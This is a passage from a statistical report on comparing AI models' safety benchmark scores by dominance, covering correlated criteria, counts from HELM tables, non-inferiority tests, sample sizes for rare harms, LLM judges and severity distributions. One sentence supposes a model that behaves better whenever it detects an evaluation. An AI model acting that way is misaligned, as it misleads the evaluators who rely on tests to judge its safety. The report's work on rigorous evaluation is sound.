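*From Gaussian to stable and back* (Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues, 2026) credits the threshold to Bollobás and Brightwell's earlier work on chains in random orders, and studies how much the number of dominated models varies around its average below the threshold. The variation follows a normal curve while $d$ is below about $2.315 \ln n$. Between $2.315 \ln n$ and $2.462 \ln n$ it follows a "stable" law, which has a much heavier tail, and from there to the threshold it is normal again. The heavy tail comes from rare large contributions,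 as when one model happens to do well on nearly everything and dominates many others at once. For 20 models the middle band runs only from 6.9 to 7.4 criteria, and limit theorems guarantee little for so small a group. These results do not affect the expected counts above.

Allmendinger and colleagues checked the general pattern by simulation, using artificial optimisation problems called NK-landscapes. Each candidate solution was a string of ten yes-or-no choices, which makes 1,024 candidates, and each choice added a random amount to each objective. The researchers generated 30 such problems and varied the number of objectives from 2 to 20.

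| Objectives | Share of candidates that were nondominated |
|---|---|
| 2 | under 5% |
| 7 | about 50% |
| 20 | over 99% |

These figures agree well with the two thresholds. The natural logarithm of 1,024 is 6.9, close to the seven objectives at which half the candidates were nondominated, and $2.885 \ln 1{,}024$ is 20. The theory doesn't guarantee such close agreement, because candidates that share most of their choices are not independent of each other. When Allmendinger and colleagues drew random pairs, the share without dominance differed slightly from the formula's prediction, which they traced to chance correlations between the objectives. Correlations between objectives are much larger in safety testing.

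### What correlation changes

If a developer improves a model's training data and gives the safety team more time, the model may do better on harmful requests, jailbreaks and unauthorised actions at once. So if model A leads model B on one of these criteria, it probably leads on the others too, and the comparisons can't be treated as independent coin tosses.

The case of correlation one half has a neat exact answer. Let $D_i$ be A's failure rate minus B's on criterion $i$, after rescaling so that every difference has the same spread. Suppose the differences are normally distributed, and that any two have a correlation of $\tfrac12$. We can build such differences from $d+1$ independent standard normal numbers $Z_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_d$ by setting

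$$D_i = Z_i - Z_0.$$

Each difference has variance 2, and any two of them share only $Z_0$, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is $\tfrac12$, as required. A dominates B if every $D_i$ is negative, which happens exactly when $Z_0$ is the largest of the $d+1$ numbers. By symmetry, the chance is $1/(d+1)$. B dominates A if $Z_0$ is the smallest, which has the same chance. Therefore

$$P(\text{dominance}) = \frac{2}{d+1}.$$

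At ten criteria, the chance that one model in a pair dominates the other is now 18%, compared with 0.2% when the criteria are independent. Among 20 models, the expected number of dominating pairs rises from 0.4 to about 35. The chance falls roughly in proportion to $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of criteria, instead of halving with each added criterion. Reducing the expected number of dominating pairs to one would take 379 criteria, compared with about nine when they are independent.

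Other positive correlations need a numerical calculation. Write each difference as

$$D_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Q + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_i,$$

where $Q$ is the difference in overall quality, $E_i$ is the part specific to criterion $i$, all of them are independent standard normal numbers, and $\rho$ is the correlation. Once we fix $Q$, the criteria are independent again, but the coin is now biased towards the model with better overall quality. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, averaging over $Q$ gives

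$$P(\text{dominance}) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\Phi\!\left(Q\sqrt{\tfrac{\rho}{1-\rho}}\right)^{d}\,\right].$$

| Criteria | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 46% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 10% | 37% |

A common quality factor preserves dominance because a large gap in $Q$ can outweigh the specific parts on every criterion. If one model is far better overall, it almost always wins on any given criterion, so winning on all ten is unsurprising. When two models have nearly the same overall quality, the specific parts decide each criterion, and the results behave as if the criteria were independent. Most dominating pairs in a correlated table are therefore between models that differ a lot in overall quality, and an evaluator may not have needed a careful comparison to rank them.

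By the same reasoning, the correlation between criteria depends on which models are in the table. A table that mixes careful and careless developers has wide gaps in overall quality, so its criteria will be strongly correlated and many pairs will be comparable. If the evaluator keeps only the best models from that table, the gaps in overall quality shrink while the differences specific to each criterion remain, and the share of comparable pairs drops. A buyer choosing among the top three models can expect less help from dominance than the share for the full table suggests.

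The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of hazardous behaviour and ranks models on a scale from 0 to 100. One model would dominate the other in 3% of pairs if the six tests were independent, and in 29% if every two tests had a correlation of one half. The ranking of the remaining pairs would depend on giving the tests equal weight.

### Trade-offs

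Negative correlation works in the opposite direction, and it takes only one strong trade-off to limit a whole list. For two normally distributed differences with correlation $\rho$, the chance of dominance is

$$P(\text{dominance}) = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found correlations of around −0.7 between a test of answering harmless requests and two tests of refusing harmful ones. At that correlation, the formula gives about a 25% chance that one of two models dominates the other, half the chance for independent criteria. A model that dominates another on a long list of criteria must also dominate it on any two of them. So once the list includes tests of both kinds, at most about a quarter of model pairs can be comparable, however closely the remaining criteria agree.

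Milder trade-offs can also rule out dominance if they hold between every pair of criteria. Suppose all pairs have the same correlation. With $d$ criteria, this correlation cannot be lower than $-1/(d-1)$, because the sum of the rescaled differences would then have negative variance. At exactly $-1/(d-1)$, the variance is zero, so the rescaled differences always add up to zero. A lead on one criterion then always comes with a deficit on another, so no model can dominate. For five criteria, this happens at a correlation of only −0.25.

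Over-refusal has this effect in the invented example. On the original four criteria, four of the ten pairs were comparable, which happens to match the 40% that the formula gives for a correlation of one half. If over-refusal had the same correlation with the other criteria, the formula would give 33% for five criteria, or about three pairs. Instead, no pairs were comparable after over-refusal was added. The correlation between the five models' over-refusal rates and their average on the other four criteria is −0.93.

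Training itself also appears to create trade-offs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, cites recent studies in which training techniques meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. These aspects need not be negatively correlated across all models, since a developer with better data and more staff may be ahead on all of them and still have to give up some privacy for more fairness in the last stage of training. Such trade-offs matter most in comparisons between models of similar overall quality, including successive versions from one laboratory.

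### A count from published scores

A good test of how closely real tables follow these formulas needs at least ten models and five safety criteria. We found no table of that size from 2025 or 2026 whose individual scores we could count. The leaderboard of HELM Safety, a set of five benchmarks run by Stanford University, is the obvious candidate. It covers 81 models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, and so has 3,240 pairs. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) scored 20 models in ten safety domains but published the 200 individual scores only as a heat map.

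Such tables are rare partly because developers have not run the same tests. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), which combines five existing benchmarks in one leaderboard, cites a finding that of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 had been used to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024.

We can count how often one model dominates another in two smaller tables. Both come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, and give HELM results for 2025 models. All the counts, correlations and predictions below are this report's own calculations. The first table, *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), covers six models and five criteria, and higher scores are better.

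| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

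HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam test responses to harmful requests, BBQ tests for social bias, and XSTest checks, among other things, whether a model needlessly refuses harmless requests that look harmful. One model dominates the other in five of the 15 pairs. GPT-5 dominates Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-4 and R1; Claude Sonnet 4.5 dominates R1; and Gemini 2.5 Pro dominates Grok-4. The nondominated set is Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

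The other table, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), has eight models and four criteria, which are the risk categories of a single benchmark of refusals: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. In 23 of the 28 pairs, one model dominates the other, scoring higher on all four criteria. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 are nondominated, and each dominates all six other models. They are incomparable with each other because GPT-5 scores higher on system and operational risks (0.98 to 0.81) and Claude scores higher on content safety (0.88 to 0.83).

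| | HELM Safety | HELM AIR |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 | 8 |
| Criteria | 5 | 4 |
| Pairs | 15 | 28 |
| Expected dominating pairs, independent criteria | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Expected dominating pairs, correlation 0.5 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| Average correlation between criteria in the table | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Expected dominating pairs at that correlation | 3.5 | 22 |
| Counted dominating pairs | 5 | 23 |

The formula for independent criteria predicts far too little dominance in both tables. The formula for correlation one half gives exactly the right number for HELM Safety, but this is partly luck, because the average correlation there is only 0.34 and individual correlations range from −0.34, between BBQ and XSTest, to 0.79, between HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. For HELM AIR, a correlation of one half is much too low. When we use each table's own average correlation, the predictions come close to both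 counts. This supports the common-factor model only weakly, because the correlations come from the same few scores as the counts and the model assumes that all pairs of criteria are equally correlated.

The tables may differ because all four HELM AIR categories reward refusing harmful requests and none penalises needless refusals, so a strict model does well on every one. In HELM Safety, XSTest penalises needless refusals to some extent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails to dominate Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-4 only because it scores 0.01 lower on XSTest. Without XSTest, the number of dominating pairs would rise from five to eight.

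In HELM Safety, each of GPT-5's three dominance relations depends on a score that equals the other model's to two decimal places. If more decimal places showed GPT-5 behind in each case, only two dominating pairs would remain. Sampling error also makes differences of a hundredth or less uncertain. Jacobovic and Zuk prove that making continuous scores coarser can only raise the chance that some other model weakly dominates a given one, since rounding can turn a small deficit into a tie but cannot create a deficit.

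The effect can be large. Suppose each of ten independent criteria is reported only as a pass or a fail, with equal chances. On one criterion, A is at least as good as B with probability $\tfrac34$, since the only exception is that A fails and B passes. The two profiles are identical with probability $(\tfrac12)^{10}$, so the chance that one model dominates the other is

$$2\left[\left(\tfrac34\right)^{10} - \left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}\right] \approx 11\%,$$

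against 0.2% for exact scores. A table of passes and fails can therefore contain many dominance relations that a table of the underlying rates would not support.

The HELM Safety table also fits the expectation that dominance is rarer among the highest-scoring models. Among the four models with the highest averages, only one of the six pairs is comparable, while four of the nine pairs that include Grok-4 or R1 are. These pairs illustrate the expectation but are too few to test it.

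Even without its individual scores, the larger study by Contreras limits how many pairs can show dominance. If one model is at least as good as another in all ten domains, its mean, median, lowest and highest scores must all be at least as high. Contreras reports these four numbers for each of the 20 models, and they rule out dominance in 45 of the 190 pairs. That leaves at most 145 comparable pairs, a limit too high to show which formula fits better, since the formulas give 0.4 pairs for independent criteria and 35 for a correlation of one half. Contreras also writes that no provider "dominated across all safety domains", which means that none came first in every domain, but one model can dominate another without coming first in any.

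## Establishing dominance from finite test results

The comparisons so far treated the invented scores as exact. Suppose instead that an evaluator ran each test on 500 prompts or tasks per model. A's 2% on harmful compliance then stands for 10 failures and B's 3% for 15. The standard error of the difference between two rates, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}},$$

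where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two failure rates and $n$ is the number of prompts per model. Here it comes to 0.99 percentage points, so A's lead of one point is about one standard error. If both models truly failed on 2.5% of prompts, a gap of five or more failures would still appear in about 36% of runs. A's leads over B on the other three criteria range from 0.7 to 1.3 standard errors. Readers of published results seldom get any warning of this, since Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report point estimates without confidence intervals.

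### False dominance and false incomparability

Suppose the rates in the table are the true rates of A and B, so that A dominates B. If the evaluator repeated all four tests with 500 new prompts each, A would come out level or ahead on every criterion only about 55% of the time. In most of the other runs, B would come out ahead on at least one criterion by chance, and the two models would look incomparable.

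Finite tests can also show dominance where none exists. A and E are incomparable because E's jailbreak rate is 3 points lower. With only 100 prompts per test, A would appear to weakly dominate E in about one run in six. If two models had identical true rates on all four criteria, one would appear to dominate the other in about one run in eight, ignoring ties.

Using several noisy tests of the same criterion makes false incomparability more likely, because each test has its own chance errors. Suppose A truly has the lower rate, and its expected lead on each test is one standard error. A comes out ahead on a single test 84% of the time, on all of five tests 42% of the time, and on all of ten tests 18% of the time. Pooling tests that measure the same thing works better. With five tests, pooling raises the expected lead to 2.2 standard errors, so A comes out ahead about 99% of the time.

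### Testing whether a model is no worse

Finding no significant difference between A and B doesn't show that A is no worse than B. Small tests rarely find significant differences, so accepting such a result as proof would reward developers for testing too little. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, makes the general point that failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't make it true, and that the sample may have been too small.

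A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by requiring positive evidence. It uses a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall on a criterion that the parties agree in advance to count as no worse. The procedure for A against B is as follows:

1. Before anyone sees the results, choose a margin $\delta_i$ for each criterion $i$.
2. Test both models and calculate an upper confidence limit for A's failure rate minus B's. At the one-sided 5% level, the limit is the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors.
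3. A passes criterion $i$ if this upper limit is below $\delta_i$.
4. Claim that A is no worse throughout only if A passes every criterion.

A margin of zero would make this test nearly useless for two models with the same true rate, because the upper limit would fall below zero in only 5% of runs, however many prompts the evaluator uses.

With 500 prompts per model on each criterion, the results for A and B are:

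| Criterion | A's rate minus B's (points) | Upper limit (points) | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | −1 | 0.62 | pass | pass |
| Jailbreak success | −2 | 0.98 | pass | pass |
| Knowing falsehood | −1 | 1.37 | pass | fail |
| Unauthorised action | −1 | 0.26 | pass | pass |

The evaluator can claim that A is no worse than B on any measure with a margin of 2 points, but not with a margin of 1 point.

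The choice of margin can therefore decide the result. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) requires drug companies to justify their margins on clinical and statistical grounds, and says that no rule can cover every situation. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action would be much worse than a review. Both also use a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, which is stricter than the level in the example.

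For rare failures, a margin of 2 percentage points is usually too generous. B takes unauthorised actions in 2% of tasks, so a model that took them in 3.9% would count as no worse, despite doing so almost twice as often. An evaluator should set each margin based on how much extra harm people would accept, not on how many prompts are available, and then work out how many prompts that margin requires.

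The normal approximation behind the upper limits also becomes unreliable near 0% and 100%. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tested whether speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller model draft its text, changed scores by more than 3 points in either direction. Of 27 comparisons, 25 passed. The other two, both on capability tests, failed although the observed difference was exactly zero, because the approximation is unreliable at the top of the scale. Evaluators should use exact methods when counts are very low or very high.

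### One joint claim from several tests

Running many tests usually calls for a correction, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. A claim that A is no worse than B on any measure doesn't need one. Berger proved this for product inspection in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980; journal version 1982). In his example, an upholstery fabric must meet standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The inspector tests each property at level $\alpha$ and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians now call this an intersection-union test.

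The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the joint claim is false, so that on some criterion $k$ A's true shortfall is at least the margin. To make the joint claim by mistake, the evaluator must see A pass every test, including the test on criterion $k$. The chance of passing that one is at most $\alpha$, so

$$P(\text{A passes every test}) \le P(\text{A passes test } k) \le \alpha.$$

The argument holds however the tests are correlated. In the worst case, A just fails on one criterion and is far ahead on all the others, and the error rate comes close to $\alpha$. If A just fails on two criteria and their tests are independent, each at the 5% level, the chance of a false claim is at most 0.25%.

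The joint test is very cautious when A fails on several criteria. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, constructed a more powerful test for normally distributed data. However, Berger's report gives conditions under which any test that beats the joint test can sometimes change a pass to a fail when the data improve. Such a test would be hard to defend in a safety comparison, because a model could lose its certificate by failing less often.

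Requiring every test to pass lowers power, the chance of establishing a claim that is true, so evaluators need more data to restore it. If A has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The FDA gives the same warning for drugs that must succeed on two endpoints, where 80% power on each leaves 64% for both. It does not allow companies to compensate by relaxing the significance level on each endpoint.

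### Showing that a model is better

Dominance also requires A to be better on at least one criterion. Testing this part does need a correction, because one success is enough and each extra criterion gives A another chance to succeed by luck. The FDA calculates that ten independent endpoints, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, have about a 22% chance of producing at least one.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With four criteria and an overall level of 5%, the evaluator tests whether A is better on each criterion at the 1.25% level. Combining this with the test that A is no worse on any criterion needs no further correction, because A must pass both parts and the intersection-union argument applies again.

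An evaluator who names one criterion in advance can test for a lead on it at the full 5% level. Establishing A's lead over B on unauthorised action with 90% power would then take about 2,530 tasks per model, compared with about 3,660 at the corrected level. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), which compares ways of training image generators, tests non-inferiority and superiority separately. A method must be non-inferior on both benchmarks, with no correction, and the researchers then call it strictly superior only on a benchmark where the whole interval lies above zero.

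To establish that two models are incomparable, the evaluator must show that A is better on some criterion and that B is better on another. Each direction can be shown on any of several criteria, so each needs its own Bonferroni correction, but requiring both directions calls for no further correction. With 500 prompts per test, A's lead over E on harmful compliance (10 failures against 30) is easily significant at the corrected 1.25% level. E's lead on jailbreak success (25 failures against 40) is not, because a lead that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The evaluator therefore cannot yet call A and E incomparable, even though each has the better point estimate on one criterion.

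*Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020) describes a related test from optimisation research, proposed by de Campos and Benavoli, for comparing two algorithms scored on several measures across many problems. It checks whether one pattern of wins and losses on those measures is more common than any other. Evaluators could use it for AI agents if they scored every task on every criterion. However, dominance compares overall failure rates, and the pattern in those rates may differ from the most common pattern across tasks.

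### How many prompts are enough

Suppose two models have the same true failure rate $p$, and an evaluator wants to show that one is no worse than the other with margin $\delta$. If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{\text{power}})^2 \; 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2},$$

where the $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For a 5% failure rate, a margin of 2 points, a one-sided 5% level and 90% power,

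$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}035.$$

For 90% power on the joint claim over ten criteria, each test needs power of $0.9^{1/10}$, or about 99%. This raises the normal quantile for power from 1.282 to 2.309 and the required sample size to about 3,700 prompts per criterion.

| Criteria | Joint power with 2,035 prompts on each | Prompts on each for 90% joint power | Total prompts per model |
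|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2,035 | 2,035 |
| 4 | 66% | 3,060 | 12,240 |
| 10 | 35% | 3,710 | 37,100 |
| 20 | 12% | 4,200 | 84,000 |

The number of prompts needed per criterion rises slowly as criteria are added, so the total grows faster than the number of criteria. Halving the margin to one point would quadruple every sample size in the table. With only 500 prompts per criterion, power is 42% on one criterion and about 0.02% on ten together, so an evaluator testing ten criteria would almost never show that two equally safe models are equally safe.

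The assumption here is that, for a given pair of models, the chance errors of the tests are independent across criteria. This is reasonable when each criterion has its own prompts, even if models that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others. The sample sizes may be larger than needed, because a model that is truly ahead on a criterion passes more easily than one that is only level with the other model.

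### Rare harms

If a model fails in none of $n$ independent trials, its true failure rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero failures in 1,000 trials therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Two models with clean results would tie in a table of scores, but one might never fail and the other might fail once in every 400 uses. For harmless mistakes that uncertainty may be acceptable, whereas for help with a biological weapon it is not. A margin of 0.01 points would require about 30,000 trials of model A without a single failure. (B's result would not matter then, since B's rate cannot be below zero.)

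Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used this kind of calculation to estimate how often each of eight widely used evaluation suites would detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a version of SafetyBench with 2,100. HarmBench reached 18.7%. For 80% power at the one-sided 5% level, each model would need about 3,679 prompts. At a starting failure rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough prompts for 80% power.

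Kaur also calculated the chance that a model produces no failures at all even though its true failure rate is above zero:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Her conclusion still allows benchmarks to be informative about fairly common failures. If the only question is whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean result on 520 prompts divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by only 0.77, which is very weak evidence. She calculates that for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds of the higher rate when it is double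 the lower one.

Kaur states most of the audit's limits herself. It used assumed failure rates and took only the number of prompts from each suite. The suites also measure different things; XSTest's 250 prompts, for example, test for needless refusals. But the arithmetic is standard, and the gap for the rarest harms is so wide that moderate changes to the assumptions would not close it.

A better way to search for rare harms is to use attackers who adapt. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign, an organised attempt to make a model misbehave, that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. But an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial. If the campaign succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models,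 its failure provides no evidence.

If the criteria include a catastrophic harm with a suitably tiny margin, an ordinary benchmark will almost never prove the joint claim. Dropping that criterion or widening its margin after seeing the results would be cheating. An evaluator can instead report what the tests established on the other criteria and give the upper limit for the rare harm separately.

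### Paired and related prompts

Evaluators usually give both models the same prompts, which can make a comparison more precise. Prompts on which both models fail or both succeed show no difference between them, so McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which exactly one model fails.

Suppose A fails 10 of 500 prompts and B fails 15 of the same 500. If they have no failures in common, A alone fails 10 prompts and B alone fails 15, and a split at least that favourable to A would arise by chance about 21% of the time. If B also fails all ten of the prompts that A fails, the split is 0 to 5, and the chance is about 3%. The published failure rates are 2% and 3% in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each prompt to tell which case applies. Pairing the results by prompt can also reduce the number of prompts needed, from 2,035 in the earlier calculation to about 1,020 if the two models'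 failures have a correlation of one half.

Related prompts have the opposite effect. Benchmark designers often write many versions of a few basic requests, and a model that fails on one version is likely to fail on others. With $m$ prompts in each family and a correlation of $\rho$ within families, the evaluator needs roughly $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many prompts. For families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the evaluator needs about 3,870 prompts instead of 2,035. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test that accounts for both effects when two models are compared on the same clustered data.

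Repeating the same tasks adds less information than running new ones. *Stateful CARS* (2026), which tests a method for controlling AI agents, ran six variants on the same 15 tasks, for 90 paired runs. It treats the task as the unit of analysis because the 90 runs were not independent. Four of the six variants failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.10 only because their intervals were too wide, which the paper describes as a lack of power and not as evidence of harm. Two variants of one configuration moved the score by the same amount in opposite directions.

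Outsiders often cannot make these corrections. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the disclosures described how the trials depended on one another.

### Errors that more prompts cannot fix

Many evaluators use another language model as a judge to decide which answers are harmful. Suppose the judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. A's measured rate of harmful compliance rises from 2% to 3.8%, and B's rises from 3% to 4.6%. With 500 prompts, A's lead shrinks from 1.0 standard errors to 0.7.

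This shrinkage is dangerous in a non-inferiority test because it makes a worse model look acceptable. With the same judge, a true shortfall of 2.2 points would show up as about 1.9 points, inside a 2-point margin, so a large enough test would pass the model. An evaluator should check the judge against careful human labels before using it to support a claim that one model is no worse than another.

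The problem is even worse if the judge's error rates differ between models. If it wrongly flags 2% of A's safe answers but only 0.5% of B's, perhaps because B refuses in plainer words, A's measured rate is 3.8% and B's is 3.2%. B now looks safer, and testing more prompts would make the evaluator more confident in this wrong conclusion.

Similarly, if A behaves better whenever it detects an evaluation and B doesn't, A may appear to dominate B even though it is less safe in use. Confidence intervals don't cover this error or the error from differences between test prompts and real ones, because they describe how a model behaves on prompts like those in the test and under test conditions. Kaur found that prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other about three times as closely as they resemble 9,089 real user queries, although she points out that ordinary queries are a poor guide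 to what attackers send. Tuning a model on a public test set adds another source of error.

### Three verdicts

With finite data, an evaluator can reach one of three verdicts on a pair of models:

- Dominance: A passes the non-inferiority test on every criterion and has an established lead on at least one, while B has no established lead on any.
- Incomparable: each model has an established lead on some criterion.
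- Unresolved: the data support neither verdict.

The condition that B has no established lead matters in very large tests. If A leads by half a point on one criterion and B by half a point on another, both could pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points, and without this condition each would seem to dominate the other. Under these rules they are incomparable, and the evaluator can add that the differences lie within the margins. A dominance verdict holds only within the margins, so small tolerated shortfalls can add up along a chain of models.

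Applying the rules to the invented example gives the results below. The calculation assumes that the observed rates equal those in the table, that each model gets its own sample of prompts, and that every criterion has a margin of 2 points. Fisher's exact test, which uses the failure counts directly, checks each lead at the 1.25% level.

| Pair | If the scores were exact | 500 prompts per criterion | 2,000 prompts per criterion |
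|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A dominates B | unresolved | A dominates B |
| A, C | incomparable | unresolved | incomparable |
| A, D | A dominates D | unresolved | A dominates D |
| A, E | incomparable | unresolved | incomparable |
| B, C | incomparable | unresolved | unresolved |
| B, D | B dominates D | unresolved | unresolved |
| B, E | incomparable | unresolved | incomparable |
| C, D | C dominates D | unresolved | C dominates D |
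| C, E | incomparable | incomparable | incomparable |
| D, E | incomparable | unresolved | incomparable |

With 500 prompts per criterion, nine of the ten pairs are unresolved. C clearly leads D on harmful compliance, but the pair is unresolved because both models have jailbreak rates of 12% and the upper limit for the difference is 3.4 points. With 2,000 prompts, only two pairs are unresolved. B passes the non-inferiority test against D on every criterion at both sample sizes, but its leads are too small to establish that it is better on any of them.

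The same distinctions appear in results for real models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares agents on 40 scenarios, using four judges and two measures, a failure rate and a severity score. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the next-best model on each measure, and the intervals for both differences exclude zero, which supports a claim of dominance on those two criteria. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3.6-27B, both intervals contain zero, and the researchers don't claim a safety gap. This leaves the pair unresolved and doesn't show that they are equally safe, because with only 40 scenarios, intervals in this study often span about 30 percentage points.

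An unresolved pair needs more testing, but more testing of an incomparable pair would only confirm that each model is better on some measure. Shan and colleagues use this difference to reduce testing when they look for the nondominated models. Their procedure works in rounds and keeps a list of models whose status is undetermined. Once the evidence is strong enough to place a model inside or outside the nondominated set, the procedure removes it from the list and uses the remaining comparisons on the others. The confidence threshold accounts for these repeated looks at the data, unlike a fixed test that an evaluator repeats with more prompts until the result is significant. Near-ties need many comparisons under any procedure, because halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number needed to detect it.

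## Comparing how severe failures are, not only how frequent

A failure rate counts every failure the same. In the invented example, A carries out 2% of harmful requests and B carries out 3%, so A is ahead on harmful compliance. Suppose an evaluator now grades each harmful answer and counts the grades per 1,000 requests:

| Model | Minor | Serious | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
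| B | 27 | 2 | 1 | 30 |

A still fails less often than B, but it gives four times as many severe answers. Few people who saw the grades would call A the safer model on this criterion.

Even a finely graded score can end up as a plain failure rate. In *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, a classifier estimates how likely each of 700 answers is to be harmful, and the main result is the share of answers above 0.4. An answer at 0.41 counts as much as one at 0.99. The study therefore also reports seven quantiles of these estimates, from the 10th percentile to the 99th. (They are still probabilities of harm and not severities, so an obvious insult can score higher than a doubtful set of weapon instructions.)

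Failure frequency ignores how severe each failure is. Average severity accounts for this, but a model can have a low average and still produce a few catastrophic outputs among many harmless ones. Stochastic dominance avoids both problems by comparing full severity distributions, meaning how often each model's outputs reach each level of harm.

### First-order dominance

Let $H_A$ be the harm done by a randomly chosen output of model A, with 0 for a harmless one. A first-order dominates B if, at every level of harm, A is no more likely than B to reach or exceed it:

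$$P(H_A \ge t) \le P(H_B \ge t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This means $F_A(t) \ge F_B(t)$ for every $t$, where $F_A(t) = P(H_A \le t)$ is the cumulative distribution of $H_A$. Finance papers usually reverse the inequality because they compare gains, where more is better.

Quantiles give a more intuitive version. In *Some indices to measure departures from stochastic order*, del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2018) line up 20 men and 20 women separately by height and compare the two people at each rank. An evaluator with equal numbers of outputs from models A and B can likewise sort each set from least to most harmful. A dominates if its output at every rank is no more harmful than B's.

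In the table above, 20 of A's answers are at least minor failures, 10 are at least serious and 4 are severe. B's counts are 30, 3 and 1. A has the lower count at the first level and B at the other two, so neither dominates. With a fixed list of levels, first-order dominance is the same as ordinary Pareto dominance with one criterion per level.

Everyone who prefers less harm to more must accept a first-order verdict. Suppose a judge assigns badness $v(t)$ to harm of size $t$, and the possible harms are $0 = t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_K$. The average badness of a model's outputs is

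$$\mathbb{E}[v(H)] = v(0) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(v(t_k) - v(t_{k-1})\big)\, P(H \ge t_k).$$

The differences in brackets are never negative for a judge who prefers less harm, so they act as weights on the severity levels. All such judges therefore agree for the same reason that people who weight the criteria differently agree about ordinary dominance.

### Second-order dominance

Suppose model X causes harm of size 1 in 10% of cases, model Y causes harm of size 10 in 1% of cases, and both are otherwise harmless. The average harm is 0.1 for each, although Y looks ten times safer by failure rate. Neither model first-order stochastically dominates the other, because X is more likely to cause harm of at least 1 (10% against 1%), but only Y causes harm greater than 1.

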